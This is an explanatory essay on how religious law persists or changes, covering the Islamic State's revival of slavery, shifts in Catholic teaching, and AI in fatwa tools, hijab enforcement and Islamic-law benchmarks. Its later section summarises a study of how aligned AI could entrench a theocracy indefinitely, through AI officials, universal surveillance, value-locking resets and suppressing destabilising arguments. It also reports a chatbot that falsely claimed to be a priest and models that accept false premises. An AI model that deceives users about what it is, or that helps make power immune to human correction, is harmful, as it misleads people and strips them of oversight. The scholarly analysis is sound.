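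In late 2014 the Islamic State's research and fatwa department issued a question-and-answer pamphlet about captives. Following classical law, it barred owners from selling a woman who had borne them a child. It also permitted them to have sex with some girls who had not reached puberty. A notice from Homs province in Syria required fighters to register before attending a slave market and to submit bids in sealed envelopes.

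### What investigators found

*They came to destroy* (2016), the report of the UN Human Rights Council's commission of inquiry on Syria, concluded that the Islamic State had committed genocide against the Yazidis. The commission interviewed 45 people, including survivors, and checked their accounts against documents, photographs and satellite images. Fighters separated families soon after capturing them. They killed men and older boys who refused to convert to Islam, and forced those who did convert to dig trenches and work on building sites.

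The group offered 80 percent of the women and girls for sale to fighters and kept 20 percent as collective property, which matches the one-fifth share in *Dabiq*. A Committee for the Buying and Selling of Slaves organised the markets. Women who witnessed their own sale reported prices between $200 and $1,500. When one woman's owner died without a will, she became the group's property again until a local governor could arrange her resale.

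The commission found that mass rape did not occur at the crowded sites where fighters held women before sale, and took this as evidence of how strictly the group controlled its captives as property. After the sales, most of the women the commission interviewed were violently raped every day. The group's rules gave captives little protection. *Dabiq* said that the group obeyed the prohibition on separating a mother from her young children, but fighters took girls as young as nine and boys as young as seven from their mothers.

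For *Mortality and kidnapping estimates for the Yazidi population*, Cetorelli, Sasson and colleagues (2017) surveyed 988 displaced Yazidi households, which reported 83 kidnappings and 43 killings. Applied to Sinjar's roughly 400,000 Yazidis, these reports imply that the Islamic State kidnapped about 6,800 people (95% confidence interval 4,200 to 10,800) and that about 3,100 died. The real numbers are probably higher, because families without survivors could not take part. In June 2016 the group still held more than 3,200 women and children. It lost its last territory in Syria in March 2019.

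### The scholars' open letter

In September 2014, before the *Dabiq* article appeared, 126 Muslim scholars published the *Open Letter To Al-Baghdādī*, addressed to the Islamic State's leader. It combined several of the older arguments for abolition. The scholars wrote that Muslims had agreed on prohibiting slavery for more than a century, and that every Muslim country had signed conventions against it, which were binding because the Quran commands Muslims to keep covenants. They also argued that Muhammad had freed all his slaves and that ending slavery was one of Islam's aims.

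The scholars also rejected the group's classification of the Yazidis, whom they counted among the People of the Scripture, the protected category that includes Jews and Christians. Even if Yazidis did not belong to it, they argued, many early scholars had extended similar protection to other religions, and the Umayyad caliphs had given it to Hindus and Buddhists. By this argument, the Islamic State had broken classical law as well as the modern prohibition on slavery.

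The letter exaggerated how much scholars agreed when it said that no scholar of Islam disputed that abolition was one of the religion's aims. Abul A'la Mawdudi, who founded South Asia's Jamaat-i Islami party, had defended the enslavement of war captives after Pakistan became independent. Bashir also mentions that Saleh al-Fawzan, now Saudi Arabia's grand mufti, excommunicated the Egyptian Islamist writer Sayyid Qutb for advocating abolition. Usmani's opinion appeared the year after the letter. Scholars came much closer to agreeing that nobody should practise slavery now than to agreeing that God forbids it.

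### Did abolition change the doctrine?

An Egyptian court case shows how a country can ban slavery and still protect the doctrine that permits it. In 1995 an appeals court declared Nasr Abu Zayd, a reformist professor, an apostate and ordered his divorce. According to the Islamic Law Blog's *The Problem of Slavery in Islamic Law* (2020), the court ruled this way partly because he denied that a man has the right to have sex with slave women he has bought. Egypt's highest court of appeal confirmed this finding. The judges agreed with the Islamic State that a Muslim could not deny this right, although they were not trying to bring slavery back.

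Clarence-Smith gives the reformers more credit for changing what Muslims believed. In his account, laws against slavery had little effect until Islamic movements of renewal and reform gave people religious reasons to follow them. Where this did not happen, slavery persisted, especially from Mauritania through Sudan and Arabia to the edges of Iran, Pakistan and Afghanistan. Years before the attack on Sinjar, he warned that literalists were calling for slavery's return as an integral part of an Islamic state.

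The legal scholar Bernard Freamon thinks abolition is unfinished. The Race and Rights Podcast presents his view that Western campaigns never dealt with the theological and legal foundations of slavery in Muslim societies. In his book *Possessed by the Right Hand* (2019), he argues that jurists can now complete the work through consensus, because slavery is illegal in every country and so nobody can lawfully own a slave or pass one on. This argument would probably not persuade the Islamic State, which recognised no other country's laws and captured new slaves in its own war. Freamon also launched a website to help Muslim thinkers reach an agreement that sharia requires abolition (Seton Hall Law School's *Professor Freamon creates website directed at abolishing slavery in the Muslim World*), which suggests he does not regard the consensus in the open letter as complete.

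Jonathan Brown, a historian of Islamic law, comes closest to describing abolition as a suspension. In *Slavery and Islam* (2019), he heads one section "Prohibited by the Ruler but Not by God" and asks in another whether slavery could ever be "unabolished". Brown holds that Islam always aimed to free as many slaves as possible, which The New Arab's article *Slavery & Islam* distinguishes from demanding an immediate end to slavery. He is unwilling to call slavery evil in every age because that would condemn Muhammad, who owned slaves. The reviewer Anggi Azzuhri concludes that Brown appears to side with abolition while defending the Islamic tradition on its own terms.

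The evidence supports Clarence-Smith on what most Muslims believe and Brown on what many jurists are willing to say. A believer who accepts Abduh's argument has a religious reason to resist slavery even if the government legalises it. A jurist who relies only on treaties or the ruler's decree would need a new argument against slavery if a Muslim government withdrew from the treaties and repealed the ban.

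### A preserved text and a living consensus

Copyists and printers kept reproducing the chapters on slavery long after governments had stopped applying them. The Islamic State's students could therefore look up whom to enslave and how to divide the captives, and tell fighters that these rules came from God. But hundreds of millions of Muslims inherit the same books, and no recognised government has brought slavery back. The Taliban have not restored it either, although their penal code mentions slaves.

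The main barrier to reviving slavery is the widespread belief among Muslims that it is now forbidden. That belief restrains people only if they respect the scholars who teach it, and each generation has to learn it again. Sunni Islam has no central authority that could remove the old rules from the law books or compel a militant group to accept the modern consensus, so the Islamic State could simply reject the authority of the 126 scholars.

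Preserved texts can also help abolitionists. Khan based his case on the wording of verse 47:4, despite a thousand years of commentary that read slavery into it. A government that wanted to make slavery permanent would have to control who interpreted scripture, because its subjects might read the same verse and reach Khan's conclusion.

Secular governments have also revived forced labour. Russia freed its serfs in 1861, but between 1930 and 1953 the Soviet Union sent about 18 million people through labour camps and colonies. Nazi Germany forced millions of people from occupied countries to work in its factories and on its farms. Both governments justified this with recent political doctrines that lost most of their official support when the regimes fell. The Islamic State's defeat did much less to discredit the classical law of slavery, because that law's authority had never depended on the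 group.

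## The Catholic Church: how a clerical hierarchy changed its teaching

Unlike Sunni Islam, the Catholic Church has a central authority that can settle doctrine for all its members. The pope and bishops have changed what they teach about lending at interest, slavery, religious freedom and the death penalty, even though they claim that God protects some of their teaching from error. For more than a thousand years the popes also governed a state in central Italy, with its own police, prisons and executioners. They lost it in 1870, and today the pope rules only Vatican City, which has fewer than a thousand residents.

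### Which teachings can change

Catholics rank teachings by how firmly a believer must accept them. The Jesuit theologian Sullivan (2014) describes the two highest levels in *The Definitive Exercise of Teaching Authority*. A dogma is a truth that the Church believes God revealed, such as the resurrection of Jesus, and Catholics owe it an irrevocable assent of faith. The second level consists of truths that are necessarily connected with revelation, which Catholics must "firmly accept and hold". Popes and bishops teach most other things without claiming that the teaching is final. Catholics are still supposed to accept this ordinary teaching, but it could be wrong.

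The Church claims infallibility, or protection from error, only for definitive teaching at the two highest levels. A pope can teach infallibly on his own by solemnly defining a doctrine for the whole Church. Bishops can do so together with him, either at an ecumenical council (a meeting of bishops from the whole Church) or while dispersed around the world if they all teach the same doctrine as definitive. The First Vatican Council made papal infallibility a dogma in July 1870. Since then popes have clearly used it only once, in 1950, when Pius XII defined the doctrine that Mary was taken bodily into heaven.

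Under canon 749 of the Church's legal code, no doctrine counts as infallibly defined unless this is "manifestly evident". The Church has never published a complete list of its infallible teachings, so theologians can argue for centuries about whether a particular teaching is infallible.

Catholics usually explain changes in Church teaching with a theory from John Henry Newman, an English theologian who left the Anglican Church for the Catholic Church in 1845. In *An Essay on the Development of Christian Doctrine*, published that year, he argued that Christians gradually understand more of what the apostles handed down. He proposed seven tests for telling a true development from a corruption. A true development keeps the original principles and preserves earlier teaching, while a corruption contradicts it. Newman was mainly explaining beliefs about God and the Church. The reviewer Swaner notes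 in *A Church That Can And Cannot Change* that Newman never considered development in moral teaching. Later Catholics applied his theory to moral teaching as well.

### Lending at interest

In 1139 the Second Lateran Council prohibited usury, which then meant any profit on a loan. Pope Urban III later based the ban on Luke 6:35, where Jesus tells his followers to lend without hoping for anything in return. A lender had to pay back the interest before a priest could forgive him. The Council of Vienne went further in 1311–12 and told inquisitors to proceed against anyone who maintained that usury was not a sin.

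The ban never covered every investment. According to the legal historian Noonan (1966), in *Authority, Usury and Contraception*, a Catholic in 1450 could still profit from a partnership if he shared its risks, or buy an annuity paid out of designated revenues. Even so, when Bernardino of Siena preached against usury around 1425, people told him that their city could not exist without it, according to Noonan (1999) in *Experience and the Development of Moral Doctrine*. In the sixteenth century, theologians at Tübingen defended combining a partnership with an insurance contract that protected the investor's capital, making it work much like a loan at interest. Popes condemned several such devices, but theologians kept defending them and eventually prevailed.

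In 1745 Pope Benedict XIV repeated in *Vix Pervenit*, a letter to the bishops of Italy, that a lender may not ask for more than he lent. But he accepted that a lender might have separate grounds for compensation, and theologians had by then approved so many of these that little of the ban on interest remained. From 1830 Rome told priests who heard confessions not to trouble people who charged moderate interest. The 1917 code of canon law allowed lenders to charge the legal rate.

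The teaching changed as theologians re-examined the documents, without any pope announcing that the medieval councils had been wrong. *A Response to John T. Noonan, Jr* (1999), by one of Noonan's former law clerks, describes how the *Catholic Encyclopedia* handled *Vix Pervenit* in 1913. The encyclopedia's contributor argued that the letter was not infallible because Benedict had addressed it only to Italian bishops. Rome extended it to the whole Church in 1836, but he held that this later step could not make it infallible. The former clerk points out that Catholics who want the Church to permit contraception now use the same kind of argument.

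### Slavery

The New Testament tells slaves to obey their masters, and Catholic theologians accepted slavery for most of the Church's history. Popes owned slaves themselves, including Muslim captives who rowed their galleys. In *Development or Reversal?*, published in First Things, Cardinal Avery Dulles stresses that popes also condemned particular kinds of enslavement, such as that of Canary Islanders in 1435, American Indians in 1537 and Africans in 1839. His list leaves out Nicholas V, who in 1452 authorised the king of Portugal to reduce Muslims and pagans to perpetual slavery.

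American bishops did not think the letter of 1839 obliged Catholics in the United States to free their slaves. In 1863 Newman said he would like to see slavery disappear but would not call it intrinsically evil. If it were, he reasoned, Saint Paul would have had to order Philemon, a Christian slave owner, to free all his slaves at once. Jonathan Brown reasons similarly when he is reluctant to condemn slavery as wrong in every age because Muhammad owned slaves. In 1866, after the Civil War had ended slavery in the United States, the Holy Office (the Vatican department that ran the Inquisition) still ruled that buying and selling slaves was not contrary to natural law.

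Leo XIII condemned slavery in letters of 1888 and 1890. Brazil, the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery, did so in 1888. In 1993 John Paul II listed slavery among acts that are evil always and everywhere. Noonan notes that the pope did not try to explain how such a universal rule could have lain dormant for centuries. Dulles doubts that the pope meant to settle the question, since he did not define slavery or reject the more qualified views of earlier theologians.

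### The Papal States and the Mortara case

In the Papal States, clerics held the highest offices and enforced Church law as state law. Jews had to live in ghettos, and neither they nor Protestants could serve in the government. In 1848 Pius IX had the gates of Rome's ghetto torn down. A revolution drove him out of the city later that year. After foreign troops restored him to power, he brought the ghetto back.

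Late on 23 June 1858, papal police came to the home of Salomone and Marianna Mortara, a Jewish couple in Bologna. The following evening they took the couple's six-year-old son, Edgardo. Anna Morisi, a former servant, had told the city's inquisitor that she had secretly baptised the boy as a baby because she feared he was dying. The Church permitted this in an emergency, even without the parents' consent. It also taught that baptism made a person a Christian for life, and the law of the Papal States forbade non-Christians to raise a Christian child. The cardinals who ordered the boy's removal were applying rules that Benedict XIV had restated in 1747.

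Newspapers and governments abroad protested, but Pius IX refused to return Edgardo and took him under his protection. The case helped persuade Napoleon III, whose troops guarded Rome, to support Italian unification. The pope lost Bologna in 1859 and Rome in September 1870. Edgardo Mortara became a priest and died in Belgium in 1940.

The Church still teaches that baptism is permanent, and canon law still allows a Catholic to baptise a dying child against the parents' wishes. But the Church has no police to remove the child afterwards. After the Second World War, a Catholic woman in France had two Jewish orphans baptised and refused to return them to their relatives, and some clergy helped hide the boys. French courts ruled for the relatives, who got the boys back in 1953.

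### From the Syllabus of Errors to religious freedom

In 1864, while he still governed Rome, Pius IX published the Syllabus of Errors, a list of eighty propositions he condemned. Among them were the claims that everyone is free to adopt the religion that reason leads them to consider true, and that the Church has no power to use force. He was defending a very old position. Christian emperors had begun suppressing heresy in the fourth century, and medieval Church courts handed relapsed heretics over to secular rulers, who put them to death. In 1520 Leo X condemned Martin Luther's statement that burning heretics is against the will of the Holy Spirit.

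The doctrine remained long after the papal police were gone. In 1940 John A. Ryan, an American priest known for his liberal politics, still taught that an ideal Catholic state had a duty to suppress heresy. When the American Jesuit John Courtney Murray argued in 1948 that it had no such duty, traditionalists attacked him, and in the 1950s his superiors told him to stop writing on the subject.

By then Protestants were accusing the Church of hypocrisy for demanding religious freedom where Catholics were a minority and opposing it where they were the majority. Protestants in Spain could not put signs on their churches, run schools for their own children or become army officers. The sociologist Wilde (2016), in *American Bishops and Religious Freedom*, counted articles on the subject in *The Ecumenical Review*, a leading Protestant journal. The journal published six in the decade before John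 XXIII announced the Second Vatican Council, and thirteen in the three years of preparation for it. American bishops took the charge seriously and led the campaign for a declaration on religious freedom. Noonan adds that many European bishops had seen Nazi or Soviet persecution, and that the Church had flourished in the United States without state support.

The Second Vatican Council's *Dignitatis Humanae* (1965) declares that every person has a right to immunity from coercion in religion, in private and in public, within the limits of public order. Even people who make no effort to seek the truth keep this right. The bishops based it on human dignity and asked governments to write it into law. They admitted that revelation does not state the right explicitly, and said they were leaving untouched the traditional doctrine that individuals and societies have a moral duty towards the Catholic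 religion. They argued about the declaration throughout the council's four years and approved it by 2,308 votes to 70.

Francisco Franco's government in Spain had committed itself by law to follow Catholic doctrine. In 1967 it passed a law that let non-Catholics worship in public.

### The death penalty

Thomas Aquinas, the most influential medieval Catholic theologian, defended capital punishment, and the popes' courts imposed it. One executioner in the Papal States put more than 500 people to death between 1796 and 1864. Vatican City kept the death penalty for attempts on the pope's life until 1969.

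In 1995 John Paul II taught that cases in which society could protect itself only by executing someone were very rare, if they existed at all. Francis went further in May 2018, when he approved a new passage on the death penalty for the Catechism, the official summary of Catholic doctrine. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith (2018), the Vatican's doctrinal office and the successor to the Holy Office, published it that August. The passage acknowledges that the Church long considered execution an appropriate response to some grave crimes, but now calls it inadmissible because it attacks the dignity of the person.

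The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Letter to the Bishops regarding the new revision of number 2267* (2018) described the revised teaching on the death penalty as an authentic development that did not contradict earlier teaching. It argued that prisons had once been less secure and that people had understood punishment differently. Better prisons could explain why the state no longer needs to execute anyone. But a murderer in 1500 had the same dignity as one today, so if execution violates that dignity now, it presumably did so then. Francis avoided this problem by calling execution "inadmissible". Had he called it intrinsically evil, he would have condemned the executions that earlier popes ordered as rulers.

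### How long the changes took

All four changes followed a challenge from outside the hierarchy, usually by more than a century.

| Subject | Earlier challenge | Change by Rome | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | Bernardino's listeners defend lending, about 1425 | Instructions to confessors, 1830 | About 405 |
| Slavery | Britain votes to abolish slavery in most of its colonies, 1833 | Leo XIII's first letter, 1888 | 55 |
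| Religious freedom | United States ratifies the First Amendment, 1791 | *Dignitatis Humanae*, 1965 | 174 |
| Death penalty | Cesare Beccaria's book against it, 1764 | Revised Catechism, 2018 | 254 |

The intervals depend heavily on the starting point. Quakers in Pennsylvania protested against slavery in 1688, two hundred years before Leo XIII's letter. Rome also moved faster near the end of some of these disputes. The council voted on the declaration, which Murray helped to draft, only about ten years after he was silenced.

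How complaints about a rule reached Rome depended partly on who suffered under it. Noonan observes that lenders were Catholics who could put their case to sympathetic theologians. Slaves, persecuted heretics and condemned prisoners had no such access, and most of their first effective advocates were outside the institutional Church. *A Church That Can and Cannot Change*, a review of Noonan's 2005 book in *America*, likewise notes that Protestants and rationalists accepted the new views of slavery and religious freedom much earlier and influenced Catholic thinking.

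### Reversal or new application

Noonan holds that the Church reversed itself on several of these questions and that its earlier teaching was mistaken. In his view, new experience let Christians see wrongs they had failed to see before. Dulles replies that the principles stayed the same and only their application changed, because society had changed. He thinks the ban on usury still applies to exorbitant interest. He also argues that nineteenth-century popes were resisting governments that seized Catholic schools and suppressed religious orders, and did not have American-style religious freedom in mind.

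The French archbishop Marcel Lefebvre agreed with Noonan that the council had contradicted earlier teaching on religious freedom, but he concluded that the council was wrong. He later broke with Rome.

*A Response to John T. Noonan, Jr* suggests that the two sides are partly discussing different things, because a teaching can change in several respects. Religious freedom is the sharpest change in the act itself, since rulers once had a duty to persecute heretics and now must not. The change on usury is the hardest to reconcile with official documents, because popes, three ecumenical councils and all the theologians had condemned the practice. The reasons conflict most over the death penalty. Theologians used to think executing the guilty was good in itself because it restored justice, whereas John Paul II considered it harmful even when it was necessary.

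Dulles is most convincing about interest, since charging it to a starving farmer differs from funding a merchant's voyage. He is much less convincing about heresy. The council said that the Church had always opposed forcing anyone into the faith. Aquinas taught that rulers must not compel Jews and pagans to convert, but should compel baptised heretics to keep the faith. *Dignitatis Humanae* protects people who leave a religion as well as people who never joined, so for those who leave, it reversed the rule itself. Even Murray, in *Religious Freedom*, his introduction to the declaration, wrote that theologians still had to explain how the Church had got from the Syllabus to this document.

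The Church's insistence on continuity has probably slowed change and made it safer for the hierarchy. A pope who openly declared his predecessors wrong would invite Catholics to doubt his own rulings, so he may have to wait until theologians find a way to reconcile the new teaching with the old.

### If the popes had kept their state

It is an open question whether the bishops would have accepted religious freedom in 1965 if the pope had still governed central Italy. A pope who declared it a universal right would have had to grant it to his own subjects. Pius IX thought he needed his state in order to remain independent, and the Syllabus condemned the idea that the Church would benefit from losing it.

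Wilde obtained the bishops' votes from the Vatican's archive for her book on the council. According to *Vatican II*, America's review of the book, bishops from countries where the Church had a near monopoly, such as Italy, Spain, Portugal and Ireland, firmly resisted the reforms. Bishops from countries with large Protestant populations gave priority to better relations with other churches. This is some indirect evidence that clergy are less willing to give up religious privilege where they enjoy it, though these countries differed in many other ways.

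On the other hand, 95 years passed between the fall of Rome in 1870 and *Dignitatis Humanae*, so losing the state was not enough to change the doctrine. The popes went on relying on other governments, and signed treaties with Mussolini in 1929 and Franco in 1953 that gave Catholicism special privileges. Nazi and Soviet persecution and the American example might also have changed the bishops' minds even if the pope had kept his state. He might by then have become a ceremonial monarch, or tolerated other religions in practice while keeping the old doctrine, as Catholic Austria began to do with Protestants in 1781.

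Losing the state probably made the change easier, because the pope no longer had to defend a government's laws and police. The popes had also never ruled most of the world, which may have mattered more. Quakers, American Protestants and secular reformers lived beyond the reach of the papal police, so they could show that other arrangements worked.

### Teachings that have not moved

The Church still forbids contraception. Paul VI confirmed the ban in 1968, against the advice of most of the commission he had consulted, and most practising Catholics have ignored it since. In the University of Pennsylvania's Omnia, Wilde suggests that reformers at the council avoided the issue because it would have been hard to win support for a change and Protestants cared little about it at the time.

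Popes have kept the Church's rule against divorce but applied it to fewer marriages. A consummated marriage between two baptised people still ends only with death, in line with Jesus's words in the Gospels, but popes have gradually claimed more power to dissolve other marriages. In 1959 John XXIII dissolved the marriage of two unbaptised Chinese people so that the husband's second wife, a Catholic in Indonesia, could receive the sacraments.

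The Church has not changed its exclusion of women from the priesthood. In May 1994 John Paul II declared that the Church has no authority to ordain women and that all Catholics must hold this definitively. Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, then head of the doctrinal office, explained that the pope had not issued a solemn definition. The following year his office said the doctrine was still infallible, because the world's bishops had always taught it. After Ratzinger became Pope Benedict XVI, an Australian bishop he removed from office reported receiving a letter in which Benedict attributed the infallible decision to John Paul himself.

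Sullivan treats the 1994 declaration as authoritative but not infallible in itself. On this view, the doctrine is infallible only if the bishops agree in teaching it as definitive, and canon 749 requires that agreement to be manifestly evident. A future pope who wanted to ordain women could begin by disputing that the bishops agree, much as theologians once disputed the standing of *Vix Pervenit*.

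## How an AI could preserve a religious code

In all of these cases, people interpreted and enforced the religious rules, so a rule could change when a pope reconciled a new teaching with an old one, or when officials thought a law too dangerous to apply. Artificial intelligence could take over both interpretation and enforcement. Clerics and police already use it for some of this work, though the systems of 2025 and early 2026 made too many mistakes to preserve a legal tradition on their own.

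### Tools for clerics and believers

Clerics in the Iranian city of Qom want to use AI to search Islamic texts so that their rulings can keep pace with "an evolving society" (AsiaNews, 2023). Mohammad Ghotbi, who heads a state-linked technology organisation there, said it could help a senior cleric issue a fatwa in five hours instead of 50 days, but that robots could not replace the cleric (Asharq Al-Awsat, *FT: Iran Looks to Harness AI to Issue Fatwas*). The Persian question-answering system *FARSIQA* (2025) similarly searches a collection of Islamic texts, repeatedly if necessary, and writes an answer from the passages it finds. Whoever curates the collection therefore decides which jurists the system can draw on.

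Iran's courts may also adopt AI. *Digital Transformation and Artificial Intelligence Integration in the Iranian Judicial System* (Tabatabai, Shahbazinia and Parsapour, 2026) examines the legal groundwork this would need.

Such tools could make religious law change faster. The Iranian scholar Mohammadian (2026) argues that AI can simulate juristic scenarios and bring "greater dynamism" to sharia, especially on new medical questions. Alikhani, Malekmohammadi and Gholami (2025) found that the media of Iran's seminaries mostly present AI as a tool whose character depends on its design and use. A cleric could use the same search system to find a forgotten opinion that permits something or grounds for forbidding it.

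Governments elsewhere have had mixed results with automated fatwas. The United Arab Emirates dropped its Virtual Ifta programme within two years, according to CSIS's *Chat GPMufti*, and Egypt's project worsened a quarrel between the state and clerics over who controls religious rulings. Saudi Arabia has been more cautious. Its Fatwa Robot uses only fatwas that scholars have already checked, and connects people to a live scholar for questions these don't cover.

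Many Islamic authorities accept AI for research but not as an interpreter. Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues (2026) report in *IslamicLegalBench* that Indonesia's Nahdlatul Ulama, one of the world's largest Muslim organisations, forbids chatbots to issue fatwas. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy wants qualified scholars to vet AI output on religious matters. Universiti Malaysia Kelantan's *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas* likewise permits AI only as an auxiliary tool. Part of the objection is that a jurist should have moral integrity and fear God as well as know the law. Rabbi Arele Harel made a similar point about Jewish law in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il.

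Catholics have built question-answering systems too. Magisterium AI, which the company Longbeard launched in 2023, answers from a library of Church documents and cites them. In April 2024 the American organisation Catholic Answers introduced "Father Justin", a chatbot in the form of a priest. It claimed to be a real priest, offered users absolution and told one that a sports drink could be used for a baptism, although Catholic doctrine requires water. The organisation removed the character's title and clerical dress within days.

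### How well language models know Islamic law

Elmahjub and colleagues tested nine language models on 718 questions drawn from 38 legal works, which span 1,200 years and seven Sunni and Shia schools. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5, answered 68% correctly, and 21% of its answers were wrong or partly invented. It could explain the reason behind a rule in 83% of cases but listed a rule's exact conditions correctly less than half the time. The researchers think such models generalise from a broad understanding of the subject and so seem more competent than they are.

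An AI that guarded the law would also have to notice when someone misstated it. The researchers wrote 51 questions that each contained a false premise, and six of the nine models accepted more than 40% of them. The worst accepted 86%. One question claimed that Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, set eight conditions for a contract in which the buyer pays in advance. He set six, but Meta's Llama 4 Maverick supplied eight. A ruler who wanted a particular ruling could exploit this weakness by asking a leading question.

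Newer models have done better. *IslamicTurathBench* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems between December 2025 and March 2026 on 3,465 questions about classical Islamic scholarship. On a sample of 148 questions, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.90 out of 1, while three professors of Islamic studies averaged 0.75. The professors had no reference books and had to answer outside their own specialities. Most of the difference came from questions about a supplied passage. On open questions without one, Gemini scored 0.77 and the professors 0.75. The comparison may also favour Gemini a little, because the researchers drafted questions with one Gemini model and used others as graders.

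If recognised jurists gave different valid answers to a question, Gaben and colleagues reworded it before scoring to name a particular author, book or school, or listed several acceptable answers. The systems' high scores therefore do not show that an AI can choose between schools. On average, the systems were also overconfident in their answers.

Inheritance is easier to test because Islamic law gives most heirs a definite fraction. *MAWARITH* (Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could identify the heirs in each case, exclude relatives whom closer ones displace, and calculate the shares. One commercial model scored about 90%, while every open-source model scored below 50%. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025) found a similar gap using 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Bouchekif and others have also shown that a model can choose the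 right answer through legally invalid reasoning, so a high score does not guarantee that it would handle an unfamiliar case correctly.

Inheritance rules are the easiest part of a religious code to automate. Ordinary software can do the calculations once someone has entered the relatives. *MAWARITH* used an online inheritance calculator to produce its correct answers, and *CVPD at QIAS 2026* (2026) adds fixed checks to a language model's output.

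### Cameras and an app for compulsory hijab

Iran has gone further with enforcement than with interpretation. In March 2025 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran described Nazer, a mobile app that lets police and approved members of the public report a car carrying a woman without a headscarf by entering its number plate and the place and time. The app alerts the police and texts the car's owner, who may lose the vehicle if they ignore such warnings. In September 2024 the authorities extended the app to ambulances, taxis and public transport.

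The mission also reported that the authorities had used drones to watch for uncovered women in Tehran and southern Iran, and had installed facial recognition at the entrance of a Tehran university. Facial recognition is a form of AI, but the app relies mainly on human informers and reduces the number of police the state needs on the street.

The state could identify many of the women who went out uncovered in 2025, but its officials still had to decide whether punishing them was worth the risk of unrest. Better cameras alone would not change that decision. A government could avoid it only if it no longer depended on people who might protest, change sides or refuse to work.

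### The argument for stable values

In a 2023 report for Forethought, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the fullest argument that AI could free a government from this dependence. They assume that AGI exists and ask what it would make technically possible, not what is likely to happen. Their example of reverence for a particular religion suggests that the argument applies directly to a government that wants its religious code to last.

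Such a government would first have to store the code without loss. Computers can do this by keeping many copies and correcting any that differ from the rest. The chance that random damage will alter most of the copies falls exponentially as their number grows, and copies on different continents would survive any local disaster. Copyists kept the Quran's wording almost unchanged without computers, so the greater novelty is that an AI could also record how the founders understood the words. The people who wrote the Bible left too little record of their thinking for anyone to know how they would have judged technologies they never imagined. An AI could question the founding clerics about thousands of borderline cases and keep everything it learned.

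The government would then delegate its work to AI systems that shared its goal. Today's rulers need soldiers and officials, who have ambitions and fears of their own. By several accounts, ministers in Kabul restored the internet against the emir's wishes. Aligned AI soldiers and officials would not defy him like this, and they would not grow old and hand power to successors with different opinions.

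An AI that kept learning might still slowly change its values. To prevent this, the government could keep an unchanged copy of the original system and start it afresh for each difficult case, letting it learn only what it needed to judge that case. For everyday work, the government could often reset its systems to a state it had already tested, and have less experienced copies supervise those that had to learn more.

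Random errors might remain. The government could reduce these by giving many copies of the AI the same case, with the facts and arguments in a different order for each copy, and following the majority decision.

A permanent theocracy would also have to suppress rivals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume a government that already has unchallenged military and economic power. They calculate that computing power at least comparable to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022, and they expect the price to fall sharply. A rich AI economy could therefore afford to assign an AI to watch every person on Earth, though they doubt this would be necessary. The government might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a competing power, or leaving to found a colony beyond its control.

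Finally, the government could bar inquiry that might shift its values. Even an incoherent code might last if nobody could examine it. If a certain argument regularly led copies of the AI to doubt the code, simpler systems could learn to recognise that argument and keep it from other copies. The government could also forbid some kinds of philosophy altogether, or halt technological progress so that fewer new questions arose.

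Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the parts about storage and military dominance solid. They are less sure that developers can align AI and keep its values from drifting, though they think a determined enough institution could probably do both. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society that gave up growth and new technology would have few reasons to change.

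### One new question, four designs

A perfectly preserved text still has to be interpreted, even where it gives exact numbers. The Quran assigns fixed fractions of an estate to certain relatives, and these can add up to more than the whole. Bouchekif and colleagues give the example of shares of 1/2, 1/6 and 2/3, which add up to 8/6. Sunni jurists reduce every share in proportion, to 3/8, 1/8 and 1/2, although no verse states this rule. Twelver Shia jurists reject the rule and make particular heirs, such as daughters, bear a shortfall.

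New technology raises questions that the jurists never discussed. Suppose a hospital scans a dying woman's brain and creates an uploaded mind, a computer simulation detailed enough to think and speak as she did. Her body dies, but the simulation insists that it is her. If she is legally dead, her children inherit her property and her husband is a widower. If she is legally alive, she keeps her property and her marriage, and anyone who deletes the simulation may be a murderer.

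Nobody has uploaded a human mind, and no scripture mentions the possibility. An AI that protected an Islamic code would still need to decide how the code applies to uploaded minds, and its decision would depend on what its designers had told it to preserve.

They might simply tell it to obey the ruler. The AI would ask him about the woman and enforce whatever he decided, much as the Taliban's penal code punishes people for doing what the emir forbids. This would preserve the ruler's power, but not necessarily any religious rule, since he could recognise uploaded minds one year and ban them the next. The design would also fail if the emir had his own brain scanned before he died, because the AI could not tell whom to obey until it knew whether the uploaded emir was still the emir.

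A second design would follow the text. *Theoretical Foundations of Computational Islamic Jurisprudence (Fiqh)* (Abdelwahab, 2026) proposes translating legal rules into logical statements of the form "if these facts hold, this ruling follows". The idea has a long history. The ninth-century mathematician al-Khwarizmi devoted much of his book on algebra to inheritance cases. Abdelwahab proves that the system always reaches a definite result within a closed chapter of law, one whose rules and categories people have already specified. The woman's case falls outside any such chapter. The program could divide her estate correctly, but only after someone had entered her as living or dead, which is the point in dispute.

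A language model instructed to follow the text would probably answer anyway, but it could reach different answers using the same stored Quran. It might cite the verse that says people have only a little knowledge of the spirit (17:85) and refuse to treat a simulation as a person. Or it might apply the legal maxim that doubt does not overrule certainty and presume her alive until someone proved otherwise.

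Designers could instead have the AI imitate a school of jurists and reason by analogy as its members did. The law on missing persons might be the closest precedent, but the schools disagree about it. Classical Hanafi jurists made a missing man's wife wait until others of his age had died, while Maliki jurists could free her four years after she went to a judge. Modern jurists also disagree about when death occurs. In 1986 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy accepted the permanent loss of all brain function as death, but in 1987 a council of the Muslim World League required the heart and breathing to have stopped as well. An AI that imitated a school would have to choose between such opinions or report that the school had none.

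Language models have so far imitated schools of Islamic law unevenly. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) told each model to answer as a scholar of one of the four Sunni schools and compared its answers with a standard encyclopedia of fiqh. GPT-4o, the most accurate, was right on 46% of the questions in English and 28% in Arabic, according to Elmahjub and colleagues' summary. It did much better on the Hanafi school than on the Maliki, probably because it had seen more Hanafi material in training. An AI trained mainly on one school's books might give that school's answers even when told to follow another.

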